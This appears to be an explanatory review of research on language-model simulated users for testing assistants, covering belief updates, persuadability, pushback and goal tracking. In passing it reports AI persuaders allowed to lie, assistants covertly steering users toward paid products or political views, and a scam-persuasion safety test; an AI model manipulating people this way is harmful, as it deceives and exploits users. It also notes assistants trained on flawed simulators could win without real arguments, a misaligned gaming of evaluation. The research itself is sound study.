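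Suppose agent A succeeds with 64% of people and agent B with 58%. If simulated customers are easier to serve and add 14 points to A's score and 12 to B's, the scores become 78% and 70%. Both are far too high, but A is still ahead. Now suppose that B rarely asks for missing details. Customers who volunteer everything help B more, and if they add 21 points to its score, B wins by 79% to 78%. In general,

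simulated gap = real gap + (error for A − error for B)

so the order is right as long as the errors are similar or the real gap is large. But deciding whether an agent is good enough to release requires the success rate itself, and there an error of 14 points matters even if every agent shares it.

A simulator that matches users' behaviour more closely doesn't necessarily rank agents more as real users would. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested six simulators on 351 sessions in which people had made things for their own purposes. For each simulator, they ranked nine agents by how the simulated users reacted to the agents' work, and compared the result with a ranking based on real users' reactions in other sessions. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* agreed best, with a correlation equivalent to putting 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. A simulator built on Claude Sonnet 5 matched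 users' behaviour and goals more closely but ordered only about 26 pairs correctly. The same LLM judge labelled the reactions of real and simulated users, so any bias it has could affect both kinds of ranking.

Phan and colleagues' simulator has the opposite strengths. On τ-bench its calibration error was 0.069, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5, and about as low as the error between groups of people in the User-Sim Index study. But in Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' comparison, which used a very different kind of task, it scored lowest of the six for ranking agents. *CUEing User Simulators*, which reuses 483 of the human conversations from the User-Sim Index study, also found that the methods that sounded most human did not always best reproduce people's successes and failures.

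A ranking of agents is likely to be wrong when simulated users accept good and bad work alike. In one example from Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, the user wanted a name, description, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered the logo and banner as image files, while another supplied only prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

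## Do simulated users change their beliefs as people do?

When a language model is given a person's real starting opinion, it can often reproduce the average change of belief across a group, but it predicts individual changes much less accurately. The main evidence comes from two 2026 studies that compare simulated and real changes of belief case by case. In both, people read comments instead of talking to an assistant, so the studies test only one step of a conversation.

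### A simulated user for every participant

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. The researchers avoided topics so close to people's identity that nobody would change their mind. For each topic, participants rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three comments from Reddit, and rated the statement again. Each person was randomly assigned comments that were mostly in favour, mostly against, or fairly neutral. Participants also ranked the comments by how convincing they were, and finished with a short survey about their background and personality.

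Six language models then simulated every participant. The prompt contained the person's starting opinion, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores, along with the same three comments. The model had to give the person's final opinion and their ranking of the comments. With three topics per person, this produced 1,173 pairs of real and simulated opinions for each model.

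### Errors that cancel out

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average here too, as they did in Seshadri and colleagues' success rates. In this invented example, four people rate a statement on the same scale:

| Person | Starting opinion | Real final opinion | Simulated final opinion | Real minus simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ben | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
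| Carol | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Dev | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The differences add up to zero, so the simulation has no bias on average, but it is wrong about three of the four people. The mean absolute error, which ignores the signs, is (2 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1 point.

Pohl and colleagues report both measures:

| Model | Average difference | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
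| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama's average difference was statistically significant after a correction for running six tests. GPT-5 mini had the smallest average difference but the second-largest error on individuals, much like the simulator in the invented example. Some models were also biased on particular topics or sets of comments, but these biases cancelled out overall.

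As with HumanLM's replies, some of this error is unavoidable. But the models were also given each person's starting opinion, which made the task much easier. A program that repeated that opinion would be exactly right about everyone who didn't change their mind. In the invented example, its mean absolute error would be 0.75, lower than the simulator's. The main comparison doesn't include such a program, so it doesn't show how much the models gained by using the comments.

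Larger models did somewhat better at predicting individuals. In a further test of the Gemma 4 family, the error fell steadily with size, to 0.69 for the largest model. But Qwen3-32B made smaller errors than the larger Llama 3.3 70B, so size doesn't reliably predict accuracy across families. Pohl and colleagues also tested the OLMo 3 models at several stages of assistant training and found no general trend. Assistant training may therefore harm these predictions less than it harms the wording of simulated users' messages, for which Naous and colleagues found base models the better starting point.

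### Small changes, often

For all six models, the distribution of final opinions differed significantly from people's. The models generally gave too many neutral answers and too few strong ones, although two of them did not give too few "strongly disagree" answers.

The models also changed opinions more often than people did. Participants often kept their starting opinion, but those who changed it tended to move further than the models did. The same happens in the invented example, where one real person moves three points and the other three stay put, while the simulator moves three people by one point each. The average size of the change is 0.75 points in both cases. In the real data it was slightly larger for the models. Pohl and colleagues suggest that a model may change an opinion simply because the prompt mentions the option, though they didn't test this.

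This difference matters to a developer who wants to know how many users an explanation will convince. In a test, most simulated users could become a little less sure of a false belief, while most real people would stay just as sure and a few would abandon it.

The six models were no better than chance at predicting which comments a person would find convincing. Pohl and colleagues compared the predicted and actual rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. For three comments, this is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by three. Unrelated rankings have a correlation of about 0 on average, and the models averaged between −0.04 and 0.02.

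Part of the reason is that people disagreed. One participant might rank a comment first and another rank it last, so no single ranking could have matched them all. But each model tended to rank the same comments highly whichever person it was simulating. The description it had of each participant didn't help it predict which comments would convince that person.

### The starting opinion and the persona

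Developers rarely know a user's real opinion before a simulated conversation. More often, they write a persona with an age, a job and perhaps a few personality traits, and let the model fill in the rest. Pohl and colleagues tested this approach by withholding participants' starting opinions and asking the models to infer them from the other information about each person.

The guesses of all six models included too few strong opinions, and their distribution differed significantly from that of the real opinions. When the models then read the comments and updated their guesses, the final opinions of all six had a significant directional bias. Five of the six had shown no such bias when they started from the real opinions.

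Pohl and colleagues also did the reverse with three of the models. They kept the real starting opinions and removed the demographic details, the personality scores or both. The table gives the average difference between real and simulated final opinions:

| Information in the persona | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.055 | 0.118 | 0.011 |
| No demographics | 0.083 | 0.112 | −0.003 |
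| No personality | 0.060 | 0.117 | 0.055 |
| Neither | 0.073 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Removing these details had no consistent effect. Qwen3-32B's bias became barely significant without demographics, but was not significant when the personality scores were removed too. However, because this comparison uses an average difference, it could miss that a persona helped the model predict individuals if the errors still cancelled out.

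In a separate analysis, hardly any demographic or personality measure predicted how much the real participants changed their opinions, which is a better reason to doubt that the details would help. The participants' starting opinion, the topic and their familiarity with it were better predictors. Some models nevertheless reacted to details that made no difference to people. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B, for example, changed opinions differently depending on how agreeable the participant was.

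The wording of the statement affected some models too. Half the participants saw "Everyone should receive Universal Basic Income" and the other half saw the opposite claim. People's support for a basic income fell by similar amounts in both groups, 0.43 and 0.36 points. Support among users simulated by Gemini 3 Flash fell by 0.54 points with the first wording and only 0.05 with the second. A developer who writes a belief into a persona might therefore get different results depending on whether they phrase it as agreement with a claim or disagreement with the opposite claim.

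Models also predicted starting beliefs poorly in a study of political statements. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) had 12 open models simulate 341 participants from an earlier experiment, using their demographics and personality scores. The participants had rated statements about immigration or oil and fuel, seen other people's ratings and reasons, and then had a chance to revise their own. Ten of the models gave starting beliefs that differed significantly from the participants'. The highest correlation between a model's ratings and the participants' was 0.31. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, disagreed with the statements more than people did. Two-thirds of the statements were false, so these models may have judged them correctly instead of reproducing the participants' mistakes.

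After seeing other people's ratings, the models' beliefs changed more than people's did and followed the group more closely. Proma and colleagues correlated each change with the gap between the first rating and the average rating shown. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, and significantly higher for eight. The measure may exaggerate the difference, because the first rating is part of both quantities. If a model's first rating is unusually low, the gap to the group is large, and a return to its usual answer looks like conformity.

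### Replies that changed someone's mind

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta" and explains why. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected more than 20,000 of these discussions for *Winning Arguments*, and in most of them nobody changed the poster's mind.

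In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used this collection to test eight models. They formed 3,016 pairs, each with two replies to the same post, one that had earned a delta straight away and one that had not. Each model played the poster, received one reply at a time, and answered whether that reply had changed its view.

Chen and colleagues measured agreement with the real posters by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

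κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Kappa (κ) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Half of the replies in this test had succeeded, so a model that ignored their content would be correct 50% of the time, however often it predicted success. The best model, GPT-5.5, was correct about 58.9% of the time, which gives κ = (0.589 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.178. The worst, GPT-4o mini, was correct about 54% of the time (κ = 0.079).

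Human readers are not much better at judging whether an argument convinced a poster. In *Persuasive Influence Detection*, Hidey and McKeown (2018) had untrained readers judge 200 ChangeMyView discussions, each with one successful and one unsuccessful argument. The readers' majority verdict was right 57.1% of the time, a kappa of about 0.14. A low kappa is therefore weak evidence that the models think differently from people in general, but it does show that they can't stand in for a particular person when they have only that person's post. A small neural network that Hidey and McKeown trained on thousands of these discussions was right 63.0% of the time, so the text contained some information that the human readers didn't use.

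The labels also limit how accurate any prediction can be. Tan and colleagues found that when ten people replied to a post, the first two were about three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. A good reply may have failed only because it arrived late, and a model given the reply in isolation cannot detect this. *Change My View?* (2026), which analyses the same forum, notes that the yes-or-no delta almost certainly misses smaller changes of mind. The posters had also asked to be challenged, so they were probably easier to persuade than someone who expects an assistant to agree with them.

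Each model was right only slightly more than half of the time, and the two erred in opposite directions. GLM-4.7's answer was yes for 38% of the successful replies and 27% of the unsuccessful ones, compared with 84% and 75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A developer who used GLM-4.7 would conclude that people are stubborn, while one who used Gemini would conclude that they are easily led.

The models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with people. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, and even the lowest value was above the highest kappa between a model and real posters. Checking one simulator's reactions against a second model can therefore give false reassurance, because the two may share the same mistakes.

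### What convinced people and what convinced models

Chen and colleagues also looked for features of the text that predicted success. The table gives odds ratios, where a value above 1 means the odds of a changed view rise with the feature and a value below 1 means they fall.

| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Reply contains a link | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply shares few words with the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
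| Reply uses words like "certainly" | 1.07 | No reliable effect |
| Reply uses "we" and "our" | No reliable effect | 0.90 |
| Post often uses "I" and "my" | No reliable effect | 1.16 |
| Longer post | 0.95 | 0.83 |

People and models both favoured long replies with links. They differed most clearly when a reply used different words from the user's own post, which made people more likely to change their minds and models less likely to. Tan and colleagues had also found this difference in wording to be the best single predictor of success. An assistant that learned to persuade from such simulated users might learn to repeat the user's own terms when new material would persuade people better.

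Some of the smaller differences between people and models may not be real. The analysis of the models pools answers from all eight models, so it can detect weaker effects than the analysis of people can. For example, the odds ratios for bullet points and numbered lists were almost the same (1.06 for people and 1.05 for models), but only the models' ratio was statistically significant.

Replies that relied only on emotional appeals persuaded models less often (24% of the time) than they persuaded posters (42%), although there were only about 60 such replies. Appeals to expertise or personal experience worked better on models than on people when combined with other kinds of argument. Agreement between models and people did not clearly depend on whether the post was about a fact, a value or a policy.

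### Playing the poster or watching the exchange

A developer can ask a model to act as the user or to predict what a user would do. Chen and colleagues tried both, with nearly identical prompts. In the second, the model predicted, as an outside observer, whether the reply had changed the poster's view.

All eight models were more resistant as the observer than as the poster. The change was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which answered yes to about 80% of replies as the poster and about 20% as the observer. Its answers in the two roles matched only 41% of the time. It was no more accurate as the observer, because it rejected most of the replies that had worked.

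People tend to make the opposite error, expecting others to be more easily influenced than themselves. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model gives in more readily as the poster because the argument is addressed to it and it was trained to be agreeable. When the models were observers, most features of the text affected their judgments in a more human way. For example, long posts did not make them as much harder to persuade as when they were the poster. But a developer can't treat either role as neutral, because changing only the role can make a gullible simulated user stubborn.

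### Errors over several rounds

The studies by Pohl and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues both end after one reading. In a conversation, the simulated user's belief after one reply is the starting point for the next, so an error can carry over. Pohl and colleagues call this simulation drift. They argue that because models need accurate starting opinions, each round will make the next less reliable, even if the first starts with real people's opinions.

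If a person strongly agrees with a claim and never changes their mind, their opinion stays at 2 on the five-point scale. A simulator that moves the opinion a fifth of the way towards neutral at every turn would put it at 1.6 after one turn, which may look close enough. After five turns the simulated opinion would be at 0.66, closer to neutral than to the person's real opinion.

Pohl and colleagues ran only one round, and Proma and colleagues treated each round of their experiment separately, partly to stop errors from spreading. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *DEBATE*. They had 2,788 people in the United States discuss controversial topics in groups of four. Each person gave a private opinion on a six-point scale, exchanged short posts and chatted with each of the other three members in turn, then gave their private opinion again.

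Models then simulated each participant in two ways. In one, the model received the real discussion so far and wrote only the next message or opinion. In the other, it received the person's real starting opinion and first post, but every later message came from the simulation. Chuang and colleagues found consistently larger errors in the second case.

The simulated groups also agreed too quickly. Over the discussion, the standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 for people and by 0.34 for groups simulated by Llama 3.1 8B. One human participant began by strongly disagreeing that mainstream news organisations do a good job, and still called them biased in the last round. The simulated version of this participant announced "a change of heart" and ended up strongly agreeing.

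Fine-tuning on other groups' discussions corrected much of this. Llama's standard deviation then fell by only 0.06, slightly less than people's did. Its average error in predicting how far a person's private opinion would move dropped from 1.73 points to 0.90, which is still large on a six-point scale. The fine-tuned model still did worse when it had to build on its own messages.

A simpler precaution is to keep the starting opinion in the prompt throughout. When Chuang and colleagues removed the participant's first opinion and first post from GPT-4o mini's memory, the standard deviation of private opinions fell by 0.59 instead of 0.32. The starting opinion seems to keep pulling later opinions towards it, much as a person's first opinion does in the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

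The simulated participants in *DEBATE* talked to other simulated participants whose opinions were also drifting. An assistant, by contrast, may argue for the same position at every turn.

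## Are simulated users too easily persuaded?

Some simulated users give in more easily than people do, and others object more often, depending on the model and the setting. There is better evidence that simulated users change their minds, or refuse to, for reasons that would not affect people in the same way.

Suppose an assistant argues that a city should ban cars from its centre, and two out of ten real users go from mild opposition to mild support. A simulated user moves too far if the same argument turns mild opposition into enthusiasm. Too many simulated users move if eight out of ten change sides. They move for bad reasons if they change sides because the assistant repeats itself confidently, when real users would have wanted an argument. A simulator could get the size and number of changes right and still have this last fault, which a developer who compared only the totals would miss.

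In the comment-reading studies, models tended to change their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Those studies compared opinions before and after reading, so they can't show what happens to a belief during a conversation.

### How people's agreement moves during a debate

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes PersuasionTrace, a platform that asks people after every message in a debate how much they agree with a statement. In the largest set of recordings on a single statement, 84 people in the United States discussed "Social media are making people stupid" with GPT-5. GPT-5 argued for the statement if the person's agreement was 50 or less out of 100, and against it otherwise. It could send four messages of up to 300 characters each, and its instructions allowed it to lie.

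Moore and colleagues then used a clustering algorithm to sort the 84 records into two groups by how each person's agreement changed during the debate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 44 people in one group ended an average of 0.04 closer to the model's side, and the 40 in the other ended 0.44 closer. The second group moved a long way early in the debate, drifted partly back, and then settled.

The algorithm would have found two groups in any data, because the researchers set the number of groups in advance. With more people, the groups might turn out to be the ends of a continuum. Even so, the average movement of about 0.23 describes neither group well. A simulator that moved everyone by 0.23 would be right on average, but it would make half of its users too easy to persuade and the other half too hard.

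Asking people the same question after every message may also affect their answers, for example by encouraging them to stay consistent. Repeated questioning probably didn't cause most of the change in ratings, though. In other groups, people who debated the statement they were rating changed their ratings significantly more than people who discussed something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Only nine people had the unrelated discussion.

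These participants had signed up for a debate, and people may change their views much less in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an assistant covertly argued for or against a universal basic income during people's own conversations with it, and this had little effect on their views over eight weeks. A simulated user who shifts by 0.2 might therefore be realistic for a debate but far too easily persuaded for ordinary chat.

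### A simulated user built on a network of beliefs

Moore and colleagues built their own simulator around a Bayesian network, a linked set of probabilities that can store a user's beliefs. Each of their 27 statements has its own network, which contains the statement and about 3.5 related beliefs on average. For "Students should have to wear school uniforms", one related belief is that uniforms hide wealth differences between students.

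No human data went into these networks. One language model proposed four beliefs per statement and the links between them. A second model estimated how likely a random American adult would be to hold each combination of beliefs. A program then turned these estimates into probabilities and removed links they didn't support.

Each simulated user starts with a random level of agreement within a chosen band, and is sensitive to only one kind of appeal: logic, emotion or the speaker's credibility. The simulator then goes through three steps each time the persuader sends a message:

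1. A language model splits the message into at most five claims. For each claim, it estimates which beliefs the claim concerns, how relevant it is to them, how far it supports the persuader's side, and which kinds of appeal it uses.
2. A program treats each claim as a small piece of evidence and updates the probabilities in the network.
3. A language model receives the updated beliefs and writes the user's reply.

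The second step is ordinary arithmetic. A claim's strength is

s = (φ/3) × r × 2(p − 0.5)

where φ is the force of the claim's rhetoric for this particular user, r is its relevance to the belief, and p is its support for the persuader's side, from 0 to 1. If a claim supports a belief that helps the persuader, the program multiplies the probability of every state in which that belief is true by 1 + s. It then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If s is negative, it divides by 1 + |s| instead.

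This example of an update uses invented numbers and a network with only one related belief. The user thinks there is a 0.4 chance that uniforms hide differences in wealth. They would support uniforms with probability 0.7 if this were true and 0.2 if it were false. The persuader writes, "In uniform, nobody can tell whose parents are rich." With φ = 1, r = 0.9 and p = 0.9, the strength is (1/3) × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the program multiplies the first two rows of the table by 1.24.

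| State of the user's beliefs | Before | After multiplying | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniforms hide wealth; supports uniforms | 0.280 | 0.347 | 0.317 |
| Uniforms hide wealth; opposes uniforms | 0.120 | 0.149 | 0.136 |
| Uniforms don't hide wealth; supports uniforms | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.109 |
| Uniforms don't hide wealth; opposes uniforms | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.438 |

The user's support for uniforms is the sum of the first and third rows. It rises from 0.40 to about 0.43, although the message didn't mention whether uniforms are a good idea. Support rises because the belief about wealth rises from 0.40 to 0.45.

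This design shows the reason for each change, but it doesn't fully match the human records. Claims that favour the persuader always push the user the same way, so the rule has no obvious way to produce the partial drift back. The data also give little support for a user who responds only to the speaker's credibility. In a separate group of 32 people, those who heard more appeals to credibility moved less, and the same was true in 750 debates from an earlier study. Both results are correlations, and the first was only just significant.

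### Repeating the statement instead of arguing for it

Moore and colleagues tested whether simulated users need a reason to change their minds. They replaced GPT-5 with a persuader that sent the same sentence every turn, either "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the statement. They compared the Bayesian network with two prompted simulators. The first was a language model given the user's starting agreement and told to reply as the participant. The second also had the network's beliefs in its prompt, but no program to update them.

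Both prompted simulators moved further when the persuader repeated a sentence than when GPT-5 argued, by 0.076 for the plain simulator and 0.098 for the one with the beliefs in its prompt. The Bayesian network moved 0.069 less with repetition than with GPT-5's arguments. In one debate about whether governments should be able to censor the internet, the plain simulator's agreement stayed at 0.03 after GPT-5's arguments but rose from 0.03 to 0.92 with the repeated sentence.

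This is the clearest sign in the study that simulated users can be swayed for bad reasons. But nobody tested the repeated sentence on people, some of whom might also shift a little, so there is no human figure to compare with the 0.076.

The network's resistance comes largely from its design. The prompt for splitting messages has the model return an empty list if a message contains no arguments, and the prompt's definition of a logical appeal excludes mere assertion. A bare assertion therefore gives the program little or nothing to update on. The resistance shows that the simulator works as intended, but it is weak evidence that the simulator is like a person.

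The prompted simulators also had unusually bare prompts, which gave the simulated user's opinion as a number, with no reason for holding it, no persona and no instruction to defend it. A simulated user given reasons might better resist a flat contradiction. The second simulator was given a list of relevant beliefs and did no better, but the list didn't explain why the user held the opinion.

Other simulations have shown similar weaknesses, but did not compare the simulated users with humans. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), simulated people built on Llama accepted almost any opinion at high rates. In one scenario, fallacious arguments changed the opinion of users simulated by Mistral 45% of the time.

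A simulated user who responded only to good arguments would be unrealistic too. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes an experiment that first tested persuaders on a rational program. It then replaced the program with people, because people may give in to appeals to emotion or authority, which the program ignored. A developer testing for manipulation needs simulated users who fall for the same tricks as people.

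### Arguing for and against

A simulated user may also change its opinion because the language model favours one side. Moore and colleagues paired each debate in which GPT-5 argued for a statement with one in which it argued against the same statement. If the user in one debate started at 0.01 agreement, the user in the other started at 0.99, so both had equal room to change.

In one pair, the simulator with the beliefs in its prompt discussed whether felons should regain the right to vote. The user who started at 0.01 ended at 0.93, while the user who started at 0.99 was still at 0.99 after hearing the case against. Across all pairs, the average gap between the two directions was 0.236 for this simulator, 0.154 for the plain one and 0.077 for the network.

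The gap distorts tests of assistants, because an assistant that happens to argue for the side the simulator favours will look more persuasive than an equally skilled assistant on the other side. But a simulator with a smaller gap is not necessarily more like a human. People may also find the arguments on one side of a question better, and Moore and colleagues have no human figure for this measure either.

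### Which persuader looks strongest

The choice of simulator also changed which persuader appeared best. Moore and colleagues tested five current language models and the repeated sentence against each simulated user, with 405 debates per pairing. The repeated sentence ranked second of the six persuaders with the plain prompted simulator, first with the simulator with the beliefs in its prompt, and last with the network. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less persuasive with the network than with the other two simulators.

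The study didn't test these six persuaders on people, so the correct order is unknown. Still, a ranking in which repetition beats nearly every language model is hard to believe. If a developer trained an assistant to persuade such a simulated user, the assistant could learn to stop giving arguments altogether.

*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety test in which eight models tried to persuade a simulated target, played by GPT-4o, in 472 harmful tasks such as financial scams. A conversation ended when the target accepted the persuader's request. Stronger models generally succeeded more often, but this ranking depends on how GPT-4o plays a victim. Liu and colleagues left out requests with good aims, such as asking for a charitable donation, because the simulated target could accept them too easily.

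Their other main measure, whether a model refuses a harmful task at all, depends much less on the simulated target, because a developer can count refusals without knowing whether the target is realistic. How often a model lies or threatens falls in between, since a persuader may threaten only when the target resists.

### How close the network comes to people

The main evidence for the Bayesian network is a human-likeness score. GPT-5.4 read 50 debates from each source, along with the user's agreement after every turn, and scored the user from 0 to 100. The network averaged 81.3, real people 80.0, and the two prompted simulators 64.7 and 64.2.

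The judge considered both how the user wrote and how their agreement changed. This may have helped the network, because its prompt for writing replies asks for short, conversational messages with questions and objections. The prompted simulators had no such guidance. Some of the roughly 17-point gap may therefore come from better prompting rather than more realistic beliefs.

In a second test, Moore and colleagues started each simulator from the beliefs of one of the 84 participants and measured how far its final beliefs and belief changes were from that person's. The average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for both prompted simulators. When they used another participant with similar starting beliefs as the prediction, the error was 0.151. They call this a pilot result and don't treat the differences as decisive.

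Very different simulated users can have nearly equal errors of this kind, so the error can't show whether a simulator reproduces the two patterns of movement. Suppose half of the people move by 0.04 and the other half by 0.44. A simulator that moved everyone by 0.24 would be wrong by 0.20 each time. One that reproduced the split but assigned people to the halves at random would be right half the time and wrong by 0.40 otherwise, which also averages 0.20. One that moved everyone by 0.04 would have the same average error.

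### Predictions and purchases

Larger studies have found mixed results on how much simulated users change their opinions. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations, the assistant had a hidden aim, such as steering the person towards a paid product. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four models then predicted each person's final rating from their first rating and the conversation.

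On average, GPT-4o's predictions were 1.3 points too low and Llama 3.1 70B's were 2.8 points too high, with the other two models in between. Errors for individuals were much larger, from 14.3 points for GPT-4o to 16.6 for Llama. People's ratings changed by just under 16 points on average, so a program that always predicted no change would have done about as well. The predictions correlated with the real changes (between 0.38 and 0.46), so they partly identified whose ratings would change. But the models predicted from transcripts that included the person's own replies, which is easier than simulating the person.

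The strongest evidence that simulated users are too easily persuaded comes from sales. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a model wrote the customer's next message based on everything so far. A second model classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

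The simulator was accurate for customers who went on to buy. For those who didn't, 13.5% of the simulated messages showed resistance, compared with 25.1% of the real ones, and 40.1% showed the customer considering the purchase, compared with 21.9%. The simulator hardly ever made these customers decide to buy, so they stayed interested without committing. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers were considering the purchase 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers, which would make pressure look more effective than it was.

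These customers were spending their own money, unlike the recruited participants in most other comparisons. But the study covers one service and measures interest in buying, not agreement with a statement. In Chuang and colleagues' group discussions, where participants did give their opinions, the untrained simulated participants also moved towards a partner's position more strongly than people did.

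More generally, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared simulated effects with published findings about people. Half of the simulated results showed no effect or an effect in the wrong direction. Excluding human effects close to zero, 54% of simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size, and overestimates were more common.

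### Simulated users who object too much

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found that simulated users pushed back more often than real chatbot users. The study used 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. GPT-6 Luna wrote a simulated version of the user's next message. An LLM judge labelled each real or simulated message as pushback if it doubted, disputed or rejected the chatbot's reply, or insisted on the user's position.

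Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The simulated users pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Huang then split the replies by whether a model judged the chatbot's position to be correct:

| Chatbot's reply | Chatbot's position | Real users who pushed back | Simulated users who pushed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges the user | Correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
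| Challenges the user | Incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorses the user | Correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorses the user | Incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users reacted mainly to whether the chatbot disagreed with them, while simulated users reacted mainly to whether it was right. In one conversation, a user argued that an outside observer never sees anything fall into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then restated the argument, but the simulated user said it was wrong, even though it was the position they were supposed to hold.

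When the chatbot correctly challenged a user, the simulated users objected about as often as people did. On this measure, they would be reasonable stand-ins for testing how people react when an assistant corrects a mistake. But when the challenge was wrong, the simulated users objected twice as often as people. Using them to test whether an assistant can mislead people could therefore make the assistant look safer than it is.

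Other simulators behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back after 50.0% of challenges, compared with 21.4% for people in the same conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so after only 13.5%, compared with 21.2% for people. Each comparison used only about 100 challenges.

Pushback is an imperfect measure of whether users hold on to a belief, because a user can object and then be convinced, or lose interest and leave without objecting. Huang also used language models to judge both pushback and correctness, and had not planned in advance to split the results by correctness. When a second model judged a smaller sample, real users, like simulated ones, pushed back more often against incorrect challenges. Real users pushed back against 14% of correct challenges and 27% of incorrect ones, compared with 25% and 50% for simulated users.

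### Telling a simulated user to resist

The findings conflict on how easily simulated users are persuaded. Simulated customers resist too little, while several models playing chatbot users object too much. The findings more consistently suggest that simulated users are persuaded by different things than people are. Luna responded to the chatbot's accuracy, whereas people responded to its disagreement. Chen and colleagues found that rewording an argument made it more persuasive to people but less persuasive to models. The repeated-sentence test is consistent with these results, but it has no human comparison.

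One possible explanation is that a simulated user's reactions depend on what the language model itself treats as true or right. This would fit Luna's corrections and the one-sided debate about felons' voting rights. It fits the internet censorship debate less well, because the plain simulator moved almost all the way across the scale without any new information.

If simulated users are persuaded for the wrong reasons, making them more stubborn overall won't correct that. Chen told the simulator that customers could be uninterested or impatient. The average error fell to about a fifth of its former size, but the difference between the errors for non-buyers and buyers fell only from 0.38 to 0.34 standard deviations. The instruction had made all the simulated customers colder, including those modelled on people who went on to buy.

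Simulated therapy clients have the same problem. According to *Beyond Compliance* (2026), existing ones are more open and receptive than real clients. *PatientAct* (2026) points out that developers can instruct the client to resist, but it then resists whether the therapist is sympathetic or dismissive. A real client may talk freely about sleeping badly but avoid questions about childhood, then begin to answer them as trust develops.

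Huang tried two more specific remedies. Showing Luna three real users' reactions to similar replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's, but did not make it more sensitive to disagreement. It worked better to tell Luna to use only the knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. Pushback fell from 56.6% to 41.3% when the assistant endorsed the user's incorrect position, but barely changed when the assistant challenged the user incorrectly, going from 53.7% to 52.0%. The simulated users had therefore become less likely to dispute their own positions, but were still checking the assistant's facts.

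## Do simulated users keep their goals, and change them for human reasons?

Simulated users keep to their goals better when a program tracks those goals, but few can change a goal in response to a reason the assistant gives. In most designs, someone decides before the conversation which changes are possible.

### Progress, loss and revision

Suppose a simulated user wants to fly from London to Lisbon on Friday, and then needs a hotel for two nights. Partway through the conversation, the user might write any of these messages:

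- "Great, now I need a hotel." The assistant has just booked the flight, so the user has made progress and the goal is the same.
- "I'd like a hotel for four nights." Nothing in the conversation accounts for the extra nights, so the language model has lost track of the goal.
- "Saturday, then, and just one night." The assistant has pointed out that Saturday's flight costs a third as much, and the user has revised the goal.

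If the simulated user accepts Saturday as soon as the assistant suggests it, a reader may not be able to tell from the transcript whether the simulator is portraying a flexible traveller or the model simply tends to agree with suggestions.

### Tracking progress on a fixed goal

*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* describes a tracker that splits a user's goal into five kinds of part. Tasks (book a flight) and requirements (add a checked bag) start as incomplete and can become attempted or complete. "Attempted" means the user tried but something outside their control, such as a full flight, stopped them. A preference counts as met once the user expresses it. Each fact about the user and each rule for their behaviour starts as aligned, and becomes permanently misaligned if the user contradicts or breaks it once. A language model updates the status of every part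 after each exchange.

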